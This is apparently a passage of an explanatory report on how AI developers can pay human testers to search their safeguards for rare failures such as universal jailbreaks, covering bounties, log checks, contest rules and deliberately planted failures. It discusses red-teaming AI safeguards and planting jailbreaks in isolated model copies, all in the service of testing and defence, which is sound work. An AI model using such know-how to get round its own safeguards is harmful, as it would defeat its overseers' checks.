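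At $75 an hour, the weekly fee is $3,000, and each future week of work is worth $600 more to the tester than their next best option. The tester now does better by working honestly if being caught would also cost them at least $9,000 in future gains, or 15 weeks' worth. If the developer examines half of the weeks instead, three weeks' worth of future gains is enough. The incentive to work honestly weakens towards the end of a contract unless the tester hopes for another one.

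### What can a developer see of the work?

Engineers in Gujarat could return to the same chimney and measure it again. A search that finds nothing is harder to check. If a second tester also finds nothing, that does not prove the first one looked, so the developer has to examine the first tester's work.

A developer that hosts the model can record every query. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes a large test of one of Anthropic's safeguards, tried to estimate hours worked from such records. It divided time into blocks, treated testers as active when they were sending queries, and chose the block length that best matched the hours that 69 testers reported in a survey. The estimate for the whole programme ranged from 3,241 to 7,417 hours. At $60 an hour, the bill would be anywhere from $194,000 to $445,000. The testers may also have overstated their hours in the survey. Automated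 traffic mattered less, since excluding queries that arrived much too fast for manual work changed the average estimate by under 150 hours.

Those testers were trying to win bounties, so they gained nothing by padding their logs, but hourly contractors would. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) relies on testers to report their own development time, and counts queries only from users whom the safeguard refuses more than 5% of the time. This filter removes people who may have joined to use the model for something else. It would do little to expose an idle contractor, who could stay above 5% by bluntly asking for forbidden things.

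Logs can also make honest testers look idle. A tester may spend an afternoon reading and thinking before sending one good query, and the log will show only that query.

Coverage of a test plan shows the developer where testers looked, unlike a count of queries. But the plan also limits what they can find. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, and argue that the instructions restrict which harms an exercise can reveal. They also ran 22,500 automated attacks, varying only the instructions and the target model. Very broad and very specific descriptions of the harm both led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. If human testers respond similarly, a developer that gives two contractors different instructions can't tell whether the one that found more failures worked harder.

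Clymer and colleagues suggest that the list of forbidden requests should cover every stage of the path to harm, in the proportions a real attacker would use, and that it should be hidden from the team that builds the safeguard. Covering the whole list then means more, but a tester can still do so by making one careless attempt at each request.

Written reports tell the developer most about the quality of the search. A good report explains why an approach seemed promising, what happened, and what the tester changed afterwards. It takes an expert to judge one, however, and an AI model can now write a convincing account of work that nobody did. A tester can inflate every one of these records, some more easily than others:

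| Record | How a tester can inflate it | What makes this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Bill for time they did not spend | Comparing the bill with query logs |
| Queries | Run a script or send trivial variations | Counting distinct approaches |
| Coverage of the test plan | Make one weak attempt at each item | Asking an expert to grade a random sample |
| Written report | Generate plausible ideas and results with AI | Matching claims to logs and questioning the tester about them |

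Hours are the easiest of these records to inflate, while a report that matches the logs is the hardest to fake. If the developer pays for any one record, it will get more of that record but not necessarily more search. A better approach is to pay for hours and ask the tester to explain the logs from a few randomly chosen weeks, since someone who did the work can usually say why they abandoned one idea and tried the next.

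### Who should choose and pay the tester?

A developer that wants to find and fix flaws has good reason to hire demanding testers. But when the same test also helps determine whether it can release a product, the developer benefits from a clean result. A testing firm that hopes for another contract knows this, which gives it a reason to search less hard.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. A company reviewing itself ranks lowest, followed by a second team that answers to the same managers, then a separate organisation that the company pays. Most outside audits of algorithms are of this third kind. An auditor ranks highest if someone other than the company appoints and pays it and it has an enforceable right of access.

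*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends borrowing several protections from older kinds of auditing, including public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit, and limits on auditors selling other services to those companies. It also points out that conflicts of interest are an unusually serious problem in AI because many of the leading experts own shares in AI companies. Excluding all of them could leave too few people who can do the work.

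The Gujarat rules suggest a compromise in which developers could pay into a common pool in advance, and an outside body could choose testers at random from a list of qualified firms with no stake in the developer under test. The list would be much shorter than in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms took part in the first year and measured pollution by standard methods. Secrecy would shorten it further, since a developer will not want its competitors' regular contractors examining an unreleased model. It is also unclear whether companies would fund such a pool, because the researchers raised the money for the pool in Gujarat.

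A pool would remove the tester's reason to please the developer, but it would not make an idle tester work. Whoever pays the fee would still have to read the logs and question the people who wrote the reports.

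## How should pay be arranged when several testers search over many weeks?

During a search that lasts months, testers learn things about the system that the developer doesn't know. They also differ in skill, which the developer can't easily measure when most of them find nothing. When several people search, each one's chance of payment depends on what the others do.

### One tester of unknown skill

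Halac and colleagues work out the best long-term contract for a single worker. In their model, work can succeed only if the project is good. For a tester, a good project would be a safeguard that has a universal jailbreak. Each period, the worker privately chooses whether to work, at a fixed cost. The chance of success on a good project depends on the worker's ability, which is either high or low and known only to the worker. The employer commits at the start to an up-front payment, an end date, and a schedule of bonuses for success and penalties for lack of success.

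If the employer knows the worker's ability, hidden effort does no harm. The employer can promise the worker the full value of a success and charge an entry fee equal to the worker's expected profit. Because the worker then searches at their own expense and keeps the full value of a success, they search for exactly as long as it is worthwhile.

Hidden ability does no harm either if the employer can see effort. The employer can reimburse each hour worked, up to an end date that suits the ability the worker reports. Workers make no profit under any of these contracts, so they gain nothing by lying about their ability.

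When the employer can observe neither ability nor effort, an able worker can take the contract meant for a weak one and win the bonus more often. The employer must leave the able worker at least as much profit as he could make that way. Ending the weak worker's contract sooner reduces this profit, because a shorter search needs a smaller bonus. The best contract therefore stops the weak worker earlier than is efficient and lets the able one search for the efficient length of time.

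In the running example, with a find worth $2 million, suppose the developer thinks the tester is equally likely to have a find rate of 0.001 or 0.002. A tester with the lower rate should search for about 2,090 hours, as before, but the best contract stops them after about 1,675. Stopping early loses about $4,800 of expected value if the tester has the lower rate, but saves the developer about $10,100 if the tester has the higher one.

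The able tester's efficient search lasts only about 1,400 hours, because they lose hope faster. A much weaker tester, with a find rate of 0.0002, should also stop before 2,090 hours, at about 1,740, because their work is barely worth its cost even at the start. The length of a sensible contract is therefore a poor guide to a tester's skill.

These contracts require a tester who can afford a large loss. In the example, the weaker tester pays about $128,000 to enter and receives about $1.34 million for a find. Halac and colleagues prove that a penalty can work as well as a bonus. The developer could pay the tester $1.21 million at the start and take back $1.34 million if they found nothing in time. Publishers use a milder version of this when they reclaim an author's advance because no manuscript arrived. Either way, an unsuccessful tester loses $128,000, and few would sign. If the worker cannot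 make payments to the employer in the model, both kinds of worker make a profit, and the employer typically stops both too early.

The model also limits how fast a prize can rise, since a tester who can idle unseen may simply wait for the larger sum. To prevent this, the bonus for the weaker worker, when that worker's efficient search is the shorter one, follows the rule:

*bonus now = (1 − δ) × break-even prize now + δ × bonus next period*

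Here δ is the value today of a dollar paid one period later. If the worker loses nothing by waiting, δ is 1 and the bonus stays constant. Under this rule, with one tester and an interest rate of 10% a year, the prize for a 25-week search would rise only from roughly $700,000 to $712,000.

A nearly constant prize also encourages testers to report promptly. If the prize instead rose from $300,000 to $712,000 to offset the tester's growing doubts, a tester who found the jailbreak in the first hour could gain more than $400,000 by hiding it until the thousandth hour.

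### When a tester finds a clue

A tester may learn that a failure exists before they can prove it. For example, they might get a few of the forbidden questions answered and become certain that a universal jailbreak exists. The developer would like to know this, because a tester who is certain needs a prize of only $60,000 to keep going.

A tester who finds a clue has good reason to keep quiet about it. Suppose a $712,000 prize is open for 1,000 hours, and at hour 500 a clue makes the tester certain that a failure exists. If they say nothing, they have a 39% chance of winning in the remaining time, and their expected profit is about $257,000. If they report the clue and the developer cuts the prize to $60,000, their expected profit is zero.

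Li (2026), in *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings*, studies how an employer should pay a worker who may privately discover that a project is good. Li finds that a schedule of success bonuses, fixed in advance and tied only to the date, does as well as wages, severance, payments for reports, or bonuses that change after a report.

The schedule has two stages. In the research stage, the bonus is high enough to keep an uncertain worker going. It then drops to a level that just covers the costs of a worker who knows the project is good. Everyone else quits, so the employer learns who has a clue that the project is good by seeing who is still working.

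The bonus rises during the research stage, even if the worker doesn't mind delay. Early on, the worker is motivated partly by the hope of finding a clue, which would make the remaining high-bonus periods very profitable. As those periods run out, this hope is worth less, so the bonus must rise to compensate. But a worker who can hide a success would wait for the higher bonus. Li shows that in that case, under certain conditions, the best schedule is one in which the bonus never rises.

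It would not help if the worker could prove they had a clue, because they could still hide it. The result depends on the clue being conclusive, though a fixed schedule is still close to optimal when the clue is nearly conclusive.

Li points to a similar practice at the US National Institutes of Health. The agency reads annual progress reports to decide whether to continue a grant, but it generally sets each year's amount when it first makes the award.

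In this model, a clue is valuable only as information. In AI testing, a partial failure may be worth fixing in its own right, so the developer has a reason to pay for it. But fixing it may also prevent the tester from using it to win the main prize. Testers therefore have an even stronger motive to hide partial failures than the model's workers have to hide clues.

### When the judge accepts a worthless report

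In the running example, an hour of honest search has a one in 5,000 chance of success, so a $50,000 bounty pays an average of $10 an hour. If the tester instead spends the hour writing up a failure that isn't real, and the developer's judges wrongly accept 1% of such reports, the average payment is $500.

Raising the prize doesn't help, because it raises the expected earnings from honest search and from worthless reports in the same proportion. Honest search pays better only if the judges accept fewer than one worthless report in 5,000. If an AI model can help the tester produce a worthless report every five minutes, they must accept fewer than one in 60,000. A developer can meet that limit by repeating the check. Three independent checks that each pass 1% of worthless reports would together pass one in a million, but three judges who tend to miss the same flaws would pass many more.

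*False Positives and Innovation Incentives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem in companies that test product changes on their users. An engineer who suspects that a change is worthless may test it anyway if a lucky result earns a bonus. The obvious remedy is to pay the engineer a share of the change's long-run value. Suppose a test costs the engineer $60 and the company $140. The engineer bears 30% of the $200 total, so if they also receive 30% of the value, they will run exactly those tests that are worth at least $200.

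Giving the engineer 30% of the value works only if the engineer also pays 30% of the losses when a harmful change passes by luck. If those payments are capped, the engineer keeps the full share of any gains but escapes some of the losses, so the share itself can encourage bad tests.

Liu and colleagues judge contracts by the fraction of the achievable profit that the company is sure to keep, whatever the engineer privately knows. They find that if a change normally has no effect, a bonus alone is the best of the contracts that can combine a bonus with a share of the value, whatever the cap. The company sets the bonus so that the engineer just breaks even on a change that is barely worth testing. Worse changes pass less often, so the engineer doesn't test them.

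Bounties for rare failures lack this safeguard when judges are careless. An hour spent making up failures can then produce an accepted report more often than an hour of honest search, and if it does, no prize amount will make honest search pay better.

### Several testers and one prize

When several testers search for the same jailbreak, they waste some of their work because they may try the same ideas or continue after someone has succeeded. They also discourage each other, since a tester who expects others to find the jailbreak expects to win less often.

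*Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) shows that it can be better to share the prize among the finders and keep finds secret until the contest ends, even if the sponsor has no use for a second success. The more natural design is to give the whole prize to the first finder and announce the find at once, so that everyone else can stop.

Their simplest model has two contestants and two periods. Suppose two testing firms compete for $200,000, and there is a 50% chance that a jailbreak exists. If it does, each month of searching gives a firm a 60% chance of finding it. A month of searching costs $18,000, and both firms search in the first month. The table gives a firm's expected payment from searching in the second month if it found nothing in the first, assuming that a rival that also found nothing keeps searching.

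| When the firms learn of a find | Who gets the prize | Expected payment in the second month |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | The first finder | $11,600 |
| Immediately | All finders, equally | $11,600 if nobody has succeeded, $60,000 if the rival has |
| At the end | The first finder | $9,600 |
| At the end | All finders, equally | $19,900 |

When neither firm has found anything, the sponsor needs more search, and only the secret, shared contest covers the $18,000 cost. That contest raises the chance of at least one find from 42% to about 49%.

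In a public contest, a firm that hears of no find after the first month knows that both searches failed, and its estimate of the chance that the jailbreak exists falls to 14%. If finds are kept secret, the firm knows only that its own search failed and puts the chance at 29%, because its rival may have succeeded. When the prize is shared, the firm can still earn half of it by finding the jailbreak second. But if the first finder takes everything, a second find earns nothing, so secrecy without sharing gives the firm less reason to keep searching than a public contest does.

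Sharing without secrecy also fails, because it pays a firm to search after its rival has succeeded, when the sponsor has no use for the work. It also rewards waiting. If the rival starts at once, a firm in the example expects a profit of about $24,000 if it sits out the first month and $21,800 if it searches.

Halac and colleagues extend the result to any number of contestants in continuous time. Let *w* be the prize, *f* the find rate, *c* the hourly cost and *N* the number of contestants. A public contest with one winner is best if *fw*/2 is less than *c*. A secret contest with equal shares is best if *fw*/*N* is more than *c*, meaning that a contestant would still search even if they knew everyone else had succeeded. Between these cases, the sponsor should share the prize and stay silent until a certain number of people have succeeded. These rules are best among contests that never pay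 a later finder more than an earlier one and tell everyone the same thing. Economists have since tested some of these rules in the laboratory.

Doubt about whether the failure exists makes the condition for secrecy easier to meet. If there is a 20% chance that it exists, no tester will start searching unless the prize times the find rate is more than five times the hourly cost. With a prize that large, secrecy and equal shares are the best choice for a group of up to five testers.

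With the usual find rate of 0.001 and a prize of $712,000, five testers in a public contest would each search for 200 hours and together have a 12.6% chance of finding a failure. In a secret contest with equal shares, they would each search for about 348 hours and have a 16.5% chance, but on average they would spend a total of about 129 hours looking for a failure that one of them had already found.

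Hiding testers' failures from one another helps only if they are working on the same question. If each tested a different safeguard, they would learn nothing from a rival's failures.

Secrecy is also hard to maintain if the developer must repair a dangerous failure immediately, since testers will notice that the system has changed. The developer could repair the public version and leave the contest running on a frozen copy. Testers themselves have little reason to announce a find when the condition for a secret contest holds, because doing so would only encourage rivals to keep looking and take a share.

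Equal shares are easier to abuse than a single prize. A tester who enters under two names, or passes the method to a friend, can collect two shares for one discovery. The model rules this out by assuming the sponsor knows who each tester is.

### Does a larger crowd guarantee a find?

Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023), in *Crowdsearch*, model an open call in which people decide whether to take part at all. Each person knows their own cost of searching but not anyone else's. Anyone who searches has the same chance, *q*, of finding the object, and one randomly chosen finder receives the prize, *V*. A person searches only if their cost is below a threshold:

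*threshold = V × chance that anyone finds it ÷ expected number of searchers*

Inviting more people increases competition and lowers the threshold. As the crowd grows without limit, the threshold falls to the lowest cost that anyone has, and only people with costs very close to that minimum take part. If the minimum is above zero, the expected number of searchers approaches a finite number, κ, which solves:

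*lowest cost = V × (1 − e^(−qκ)) ÷ κ*

The chance of a find approaches 1 − e^(−*q*κ). In one of the paper's examples, scaled here to a $100,000 prize, each searcher has a 50% chance of success and costs are spread evenly between $25,000 and $125,000, which makes κ about 3.19.

| People invited | Highest cost at which someone searches | Chance of a find |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $37,800 | 48.4% |
| 100 | $27,700 | 74.0% |
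| 1,000 | $25,300 | 79.0% |
| 2,000 | $25,200 | 79.4% |
| No limit | $25,000 | 79.7% |

Even with an unlimited crowd, the search fails about one time in five. The number of people who search averages 3.19 but varies by chance, and about 4% of the time nobody searches. If a developer could hire three of the cheapest searchers for $25,000 each and ensure that they searched, it would have an 87.5% chance of a find. It would pay them $75,000, slightly less than the $79,700 in prize money it would expect to pay the crowd.

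In this model, the object certainly exists. If it might not, the prize in the formula must be multiplied by the probability that it does. In the running example, suppose each tester decides whether to spend 100 hours searching, and the cheapest testers charge $60 an hour. Then *q* is about 9.5%. A $500,000 prize would attract about 10.6 testers from an unlimited pool, and all of them would miss an existing jailbreak more than a third of the time.

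A larger prize attracts more searchers, but beyond some point raising it costs more than it gains. In the paper's example, a find is worth $1 million, and the best prize for a very large crowd is about $158,000. About six people would search for that prize, and together they would still find nothing 5% of the time. The chance of a find approaches certainty only if some people would search for free, perhaps because they enjoy it or want the reputation.

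Inviting more people can reduce the chance of a find. In one case, where nearly everyone has a high cost of searching and anyone who searches succeeds, going from two people to three lowers the chance from 31.1% to 29.2%. In the same case, adding an expert who always searches, has an 11% chance of success and competes for the prize would also lower it to 29.2%. But Gersbach and colleagues show that, for ordinary cost distributions, extra invitations always help if *q* is low enough. So a developer looking for rare failures has more reason to worry about too few people searching than about a large crowd discouraging its members from searching.

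The paper also finds that a single prize attracts more searchers than the same money split into first, second and third prizes. This is consistent with the case for sharing, because an equal split of the whole prize gives each finder the same expected payment as a random draw among all finders. Separate second and third prizes attract fewer people because they go unclaimed when there is only one finder.

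### Terms for a long search

A retainer helps testers cover their living expenses, but it lowers the prize needed to keep them searching only if they lose the retainer when they stop working. If a tester's time costs $60 an hour and the developer pays $30 for each hour it can verify, the tester risks only $30 an hour. The prize needed to sustain a 1,000-hour search then falls from $712,000 to $356,000. Where logs and interviews can verify nearly all the work, the developer can pay the full hourly cost and offer no prize.

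Milestone reports can inform the decision to continue a project, but they should not lower the main prize. The developer can set separate prices for partial failures in advance, and let a tester who reports one keep working on an unpatched copy. Otherwise, the tester may earn more by waiting until the whole attack works. (Planted failures offer another kind of intermediate reward.)

The rule for duplicate reports should depend on who can enter. In a small, vetted group, the developer can verify identities and check from the logs that each tester found the failure independently, so it can split the prize among everyone who succeeds before the closing date. In an open contest, one person can hold several accounts, so it is safer to pay a single prize for the first valid report and announce the find immediately. Many programmes pay only the first reporter and keep finds secret, which was the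 worst combination in the two-firm example.

Testers need to know the stopping date from the start, since the prize that keeps them working depends on how long the search will last. In a secret contest, the developer also has to keep to that date even if someone succeeds earlier, because closing early would reveal the find. After that date, it can leave a smaller prize open for testers who already have a strong lead. In the running example, that prize would need to be slightly more than $60,000. Testers without a lead would ignore it, so a lack of claims would be only weak evidence that the safeguard was sound.

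## Can planted failures keep testers searching?

Much of the cost of a bounty comes from testers' doubt that a failure exists. In the running example, a tester who was certain that a jailbreak existed would need a prize of $60,000 to start searching, instead of $300,000. A developer can remove this doubt by planting a failure and offering a prize for it, so that testers know there is something to find even if the system has no other flaw.

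Suppose the developer plants a failure with a find rate of 0.02 per hour and pays $3,000 for finding it. An hour of searching then earns the tester $60 on average, which covers their time, while an idle hour earns nothing. A fruitless hour also gives the tester no reason to give up, because it doesn't make them doubt that the plant exists. If the same work would also reveal a real jailbreak, the developer gets the search it wants without having to monitor the tester's effort.

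The plant stops giving the tester a reason to search once it is found, which takes 50 hours on average. For a longer search, the developer can insert a new plant after each find. Over 1,000 hours, the tester would find about 20 plants and earn about $60,000, though the total would typically vary by about $13,000. If the search ends when the tester finds a real jailbreak, the developer expects to pay about $55,600 for plants. That matches the expected cost of the hourly contract, but the developer pays nothing for idle hours. The developer still has to offer some reward for a real jailbreak so that the tester reports it.

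Easy and hard plants cost the same per hour of search but spread the money differently:

| Find rate of the plant | Prize that covers $60 an hour | Average search before a find | Chance of earning nothing in 100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $600 | 10 hours | under 0.01% |
| 0.02 | $3,000 | 50 hours | 13% |
| 0.005 | $12,000 | 200 hours | 61% |
| 0.001 | $60,000 | 1,000 hours | 90% |

Easy plants provide a steadier income. Hard ones last longer and are closer to the rare failures that the developer cares about.

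### Why one planted bug is enough in theory

*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) adds planted bugs to the previous section's model of an open call, in which people with different costs each decide once whether to search. The company can divide a limited budget for posted prizes between real and planted bugs, and it chooses how hard the planted ones are to find.

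In one of the paper's examples, scaled here so that the cheapest researcher needs $10,000 to search, the prize budget is $50,000 and there is a 50% chance that a bug worth $100,000 to the company exists. If it exists, each searcher has a 50% chance of finding it. By the paper's formulas, spending the whole budget on the real bug attracts an average of 0.93 searchers from a very large crowd, and if the bug exists, there is a 37% chance that someone finds it. Moving about $6,200 of the budget to a planted bug that every searcher finds raises the average to 1.83 searchers and the chance that someone finds the real bug to 60%.

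The plant attracts more searchers but doesn't lower the cost of each one. Each still expects $10,000 in prizes, so the company's expected bill rises from $9,300 to $18,300. A prize of about $61,100 for the real bug alone would have attracted as many people at the same expected cost, but the company could not promise that much. The plant lets a limited budget attract more searchers because the company pays for the plant whenever anyone searches, but may never have to pay the prize for the real bug.

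Gersbach and colleagues therefore find that planting helps when real bugs are valuable or the budget is small. In both cases, the company wants more search than prizes for real bugs can attract. They also find that planting helps when real bugs are likely to exist, but in this example it helps when they are less likely to exist. If the bug certainly exists, a $50,000 prize for it attracts about 4.5 searchers, more than the 3.2 the company wants, so planting is useless. This example is encouraging for developers looking for failures that may not exist.

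One planted bug is enough in the model because its only purpose is to attract searchers, and rewarding the easiest bug attracts the most searchers per dollar. But this result depends on researchers choosing only whether to search. They put in all their effort before they find anything, so they can't stop early after an easy find. A real tester can stop at any time, so a plant that they are certain to find in ten minutes adds only ten minutes of work. The model also assumes that researchers are risk-neutral, so it leaves out the appeal of steadier income, which may be the main attraction of plants for testers.

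### Planting errors for a reviewer

Stopping early is less of a problem in work that consists of many separate tasks, such as checking invoices. In the mechanism that Yin and colleagues propose, the payer randomly turns a share *ρ* of the tasks into "sentinels" by replacing the AI's output with an error that the payer knows how to correct. The reviewer earns a bonus *b* for each sentinel they correct, and chooses how hard to work before learning which tasks are sentinels. Their best level of effort, *e*, satisfies:

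*ρ × u(b) × q′(e) = c′(e)*

Here *u(b)* is what the bonus is worth to the reviewer, *q′(e)* is the extra share of errors they would catch with slightly more effort, and *c′(e)* is the cost of that extra effort. In the simplest case, the reviewer is risk-neutral, catches a share *e* of the errors and bears a cost of *e*²/2. Effort is then *ρb*, so doubling either the share of sentinels or the bonus doubles effort.

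The condition doesn't depend on the AI's own error rate, so the bonuses don't have to grow as the AI improves, whereas pay for accuracy does. Extra effort affects the reviewer's pay whenever the payer has inserted an error, and the payer decides how often to insert one.

In the invoice example, a proper check costs $2. If the firm plants an error in one invoice out of 50 and pays slightly more than $100 for each one the reviewer catches, checking is worthwhile whether the AI errs once in 1,000 invoices or once in a million. The bonuses cost about $2 per invoice, compared with $2,000 under pay for accuracy when the AI errs once in 1,000. At that error rate, the reviewer will catch about 20 planted errors for every real one. The firm must also pay to create the planted errors.

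Yin and colleagues tested a version of this mechanism on survey and protein data. It cut the labelling budget by roughly 70% to 80% compared with simpler methods for the same statistical precision. However, the workers were simulated and responded to bonuses as the theory assumes.

### Forced errors with a jackpot

Truebit is a protocol for buying computation from strangers through the Ethereum blockchain. A customer posts a task, a solver submits an answer, and anyone can check it. In *A scalable verification solution for blockchains*, Teutsch and Reitwießner (2017) expect solvers to make so few errors that a bounty alone would attract no checkers. Truebit therefore forces the solver to submit a wrong answer about once in every 1,000 tasks, and a checker who reports it wins a jackpot. If a check costs $1, the jackpot has to be at least $1,000.

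Customers fund the jackpots through a tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 5 to 50 times the cost of the computation. The tax has to be large enough to attract several checkers per task, and checkers may want more pay than solvers for the same amount of work because their income is irregular.

Large jackpots also attract people who want the money without doing the checks, so the protocol has several defences:

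- The solver commits to a right answer and a wrong one before learning which to submit. Checkers learn whether an error was forced only after deciding whether to challenge it.
- Challengers lose a deposit if they are wrong, and the deposit exceeds the expected jackpot, so challenging every answer loses money.
- Each additional challenger halves the total jackpot. One challenger wins all of it, while two win a quarter each, so nobody gains by entering under a second name.
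- Jackpots rise with the difficulty of the task, so checkers have no reason to pick only easy ones.

These rules are supported by an analysis of how selfish participants would respond, but not by any field results. *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) argues that checkers might still be tempted not to check, and proposes replacing the jackpots with several solvers who must each submit an answer, so that disagreement would expose an error. This wouldn't help a developer looking for rare failures, because two testers who report "nothing found" agree whether or not they searched.

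### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airports provide evidence of how people respond to planted threats. Many use threat image projection, which adds pictures of guns, knives and bombs to X-ray images of passengers' bags. Screeners get immediate feedback, and the airport records the share of fake threats they catch. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that at many airports, screeners who score below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. The planted images are a check on people who earn a fixed wage.

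A developer could check its hourly testers in the same way. An honest tester who searches for 200 hours has only a 1.8% chance of missing a plant with a find rate of 0.02 per hour. If the developer initially thinks a tester is equally likely to be honest or idle, the chance that the tester is idle rises to 98% after 200 hours without a find. In the earlier example without plants, it rose only to 53% after 1,000 hours without a find. Plants can also help a developer decide which reports to review first. Gersbach and colleagues cite evidence that fewer than 25% of submissions on major bounty platforms are valid, and suggest giving priority to researchers who have also found a planted bug.

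A good score on plants doesn't guarantee a good score on real threats, however. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) studied a European airport where screeners caught 88% of the projected threats. But when 51 of the screeners rated a sample of the images, 34% turned out to have a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The researchers then tested 83 screeners to see how much the flaws helped. Weapons lying at an odd angle were easier to spot, but they appeared in only about one image in six and raised the overall score by only about one percentage point. Easy bags had a larger effect. Excluding the least cluttered bags, which someone smuggling a real weapon would presumably avoid, lowered the detection rate by about 10 points.

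Plants may also change how people search. Real threats appear in far fewer than 1% of screened bags, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, and people miss targets more often when targets are rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to look for a letter T that appeared in one display out of ten. The students found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in extra displays that always contained a T and gave feedback on those displays. In later experiments, students looked for both Ts and Os, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the planted displays. Eye tracking showed that the planted letters drew students' attention to similar items but did not make them inspect more items.

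Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, found less benefit when they simulated cancer screening. They compared two readers per image with a single reader who also saw many planted targets, which kept the workload the same. In the more realistic of their two experiments, the single readers found more real targets but also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not convincingly improve. Only 13 or 14 people did the initial reading in each condition, so a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed.

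Participants in these laboratory studies received course credit or an hourly wage, so the results concern how planted items affect attention. A prize for each planted item found might change behaviour more.

### What if testers search only for the plants?

Recognising a plant after finding it does no harm, because the tester has already done the search. Being able to tell where the plants are before searching is a problem. In the model from Yin and colleagues, a reviewer's effort on an ordinary task depends on how likely they think it is to be a sentinel (a planted task). If they know it isn't one, they make no effort.

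The most convincing planted failures are errors the AI really made. An AI developer could restore a failure it has repaired, as long as the new testers hadn't heard about it. But restored failures still tend to be the kind that earlier testers were good at finding. A tester who knows the developer's habits might search for more of the same kind and neglect new ones, much as Becker's students looked for the letters that were planted most often.

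Badly placed plants can even make the search for real failures more expensive. Suppose plants in one part of a system pay $70 an hour on average, but the tester thinks a real jailbreak is more likely to be elsewhere. In the running example, the prize for the real jailbreak must be $350,000 instead of $300,000 to draw the tester away from the plants. The developer can reduce this problem by spreading varied plants across the whole system and paying more for harder ones, as Truebit does. It should also pay more for real failures. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards helped people detect rare targets, although a target's frequency had a stronger effect than its reward.

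Testers will also stop when they think they have found the last planted failure. The developer can prevent this by choosing the number of plants at random and keeping it secret. If it draws the number from a Poisson distribution, which describes how many independent rare events occur, finding one plant gives no clue about how many are left. There are still fewer left to find as testers search, so the developer has to keep adding more. It can also put different plants in each tester's copy of the system, so that testers gain nothing by sharing locations.

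All of this requires testers to trust the developer, which could save money by advertising a plant that doesn't exist, or by claiming that a real jailbreak was a plant and paying $3,000 instead of $50,000. Gersbach and colleagues suggest asking a notary to confirm the plant or using a cryptographic commitment, in which the developer publishes a coded record of the plant before the search and reveals its contents afterwards. Testers can't learn anything about the plant from the coded record during the search, and the developer can't change the record later. A more demanding technique, a zero-knowledge proof, could show testers before they start that a software bug exists without revealing where it is.

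### Can a developer plant a realistic failure in an AI model?

Gersbach and colleagues regard planting bugs in ordinary software as technically easy, because a programmer can alter a known piece of code. A model's behaviour can't be edited that way. A developer could instead train a failure into the model or weaken one of the safeguards around it, but the failure might then appear in more situations than intended, or the model might change so much that testers are no longer examining the system customers will use.

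The developer also has to estimate the find rate. If a $3,000 plant has a find rate of 0.002, testers searching for it earn an average of only $6 an hour, and those who realise this will quit. At a find rate of 0.2, they earn an average of $600 an hour, but the plant is found after about five hours of searching. A trial with a few trusted testers would help for easy plants, but measuring a find rate of 0.001 would take thousands of hours.

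A realistic plant may also be dangerous. If the developer plants a universal jailbreak against a safeguard on biological risk, a tester who finds it might keep it instead of claiming the prize, and it might also work on the public model. The developer can limit this risk by admitting only vetted testers, planting the failure in an isolated copy of the model and deleting the copy afterwards. It then has to check whether any real failure that testers find in the copy also affects the public version.

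A safer option is to have the model guard something harmless, such as a set of invented facts, and to plant a weakness in that protection. The prize rewards real search only if the methods testers need to extract the invented facts would also expose a weakness in the protection of dangerous knowledge. If testers can tell which facts are invented, they can collect the prize without testing the protection of dangerous knowledge.

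## What do laboratory experiments show about working for unlikely rewards?

The break-even formula assumes that testers care only about the average payment. A developer can get the same amount of searching with a smaller prize if testers overrate small chances, but needs a larger prize if they ignore them. To study how people respond to small chances, economists have given them dull work, paid some of them by lottery, and counted how much work they did.

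### Two experiments with opposite results

In *Incentive contracts when agents distort probabilities* (González-Jiménez, 2024), 172 students at Tilburg University added up sets of five two-digit numbers for ten four-minute rounds. One group earned €0.25 for every correct sum. In the other groups, a random draw at the end decided which rounds paid, at a rate high enough to keep the average payment per sum about the same.

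| Rounds that paid | Pay per correct sum in those rounds | Students | Average number of correct sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | €0.25 | 45 | 81.4 |
| Five | €0.50 | 44 | 83.8 |
| Three | €0.85 | 40 | 87.9 |
| One | €2.50 | 43 | 98.1 |

Students with only one paying round solved 21% more sums than those on the ordinary piece rate, a difference of half a standard deviation. The groups with three or five paying rounds did not differ significantly from the piece-rate group. The one-round group was already ahead in the first round, so its lead did not come from the others relaxing as their earnings built up.

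González-Jiménez attributes the result to probability weighting, the tendency to treat small chances as larger than they are and large chances as smaller. In the second half of the session, the same students chose between pairs of gambles. Their choices implied that the average student treated a 10% chance as if it were 25%, a 30% chance as if it were 36%, and a 50% chance as if it were 48%. Such a student would find a 10% chance of €2.50, worth €0.25 on average, as attractive as a certain €0.63. The extra sums came mainly from students whose choices implied that they overweighted small chances.

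DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *What Motivates Effort?*, tried a much smaller chance and got the opposite result. They recruited 9,861 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks, to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes. Each pair of presses scored a point. Everyone received $1 for taking part, and the researchers divided them at random into 18 groups of about 550 with different extra incentives. Six of the groups bear on unlikely rewards:

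| Extra pay per 100 points | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1,521 |
| A tenth of a cent | 1,883 |
| A 1% chance of $1 | 1,896 |
| A 50% chance of 2 cents | 1,977 |
| 1 cent | 2,029 |
| 10 cents | 2,175 |

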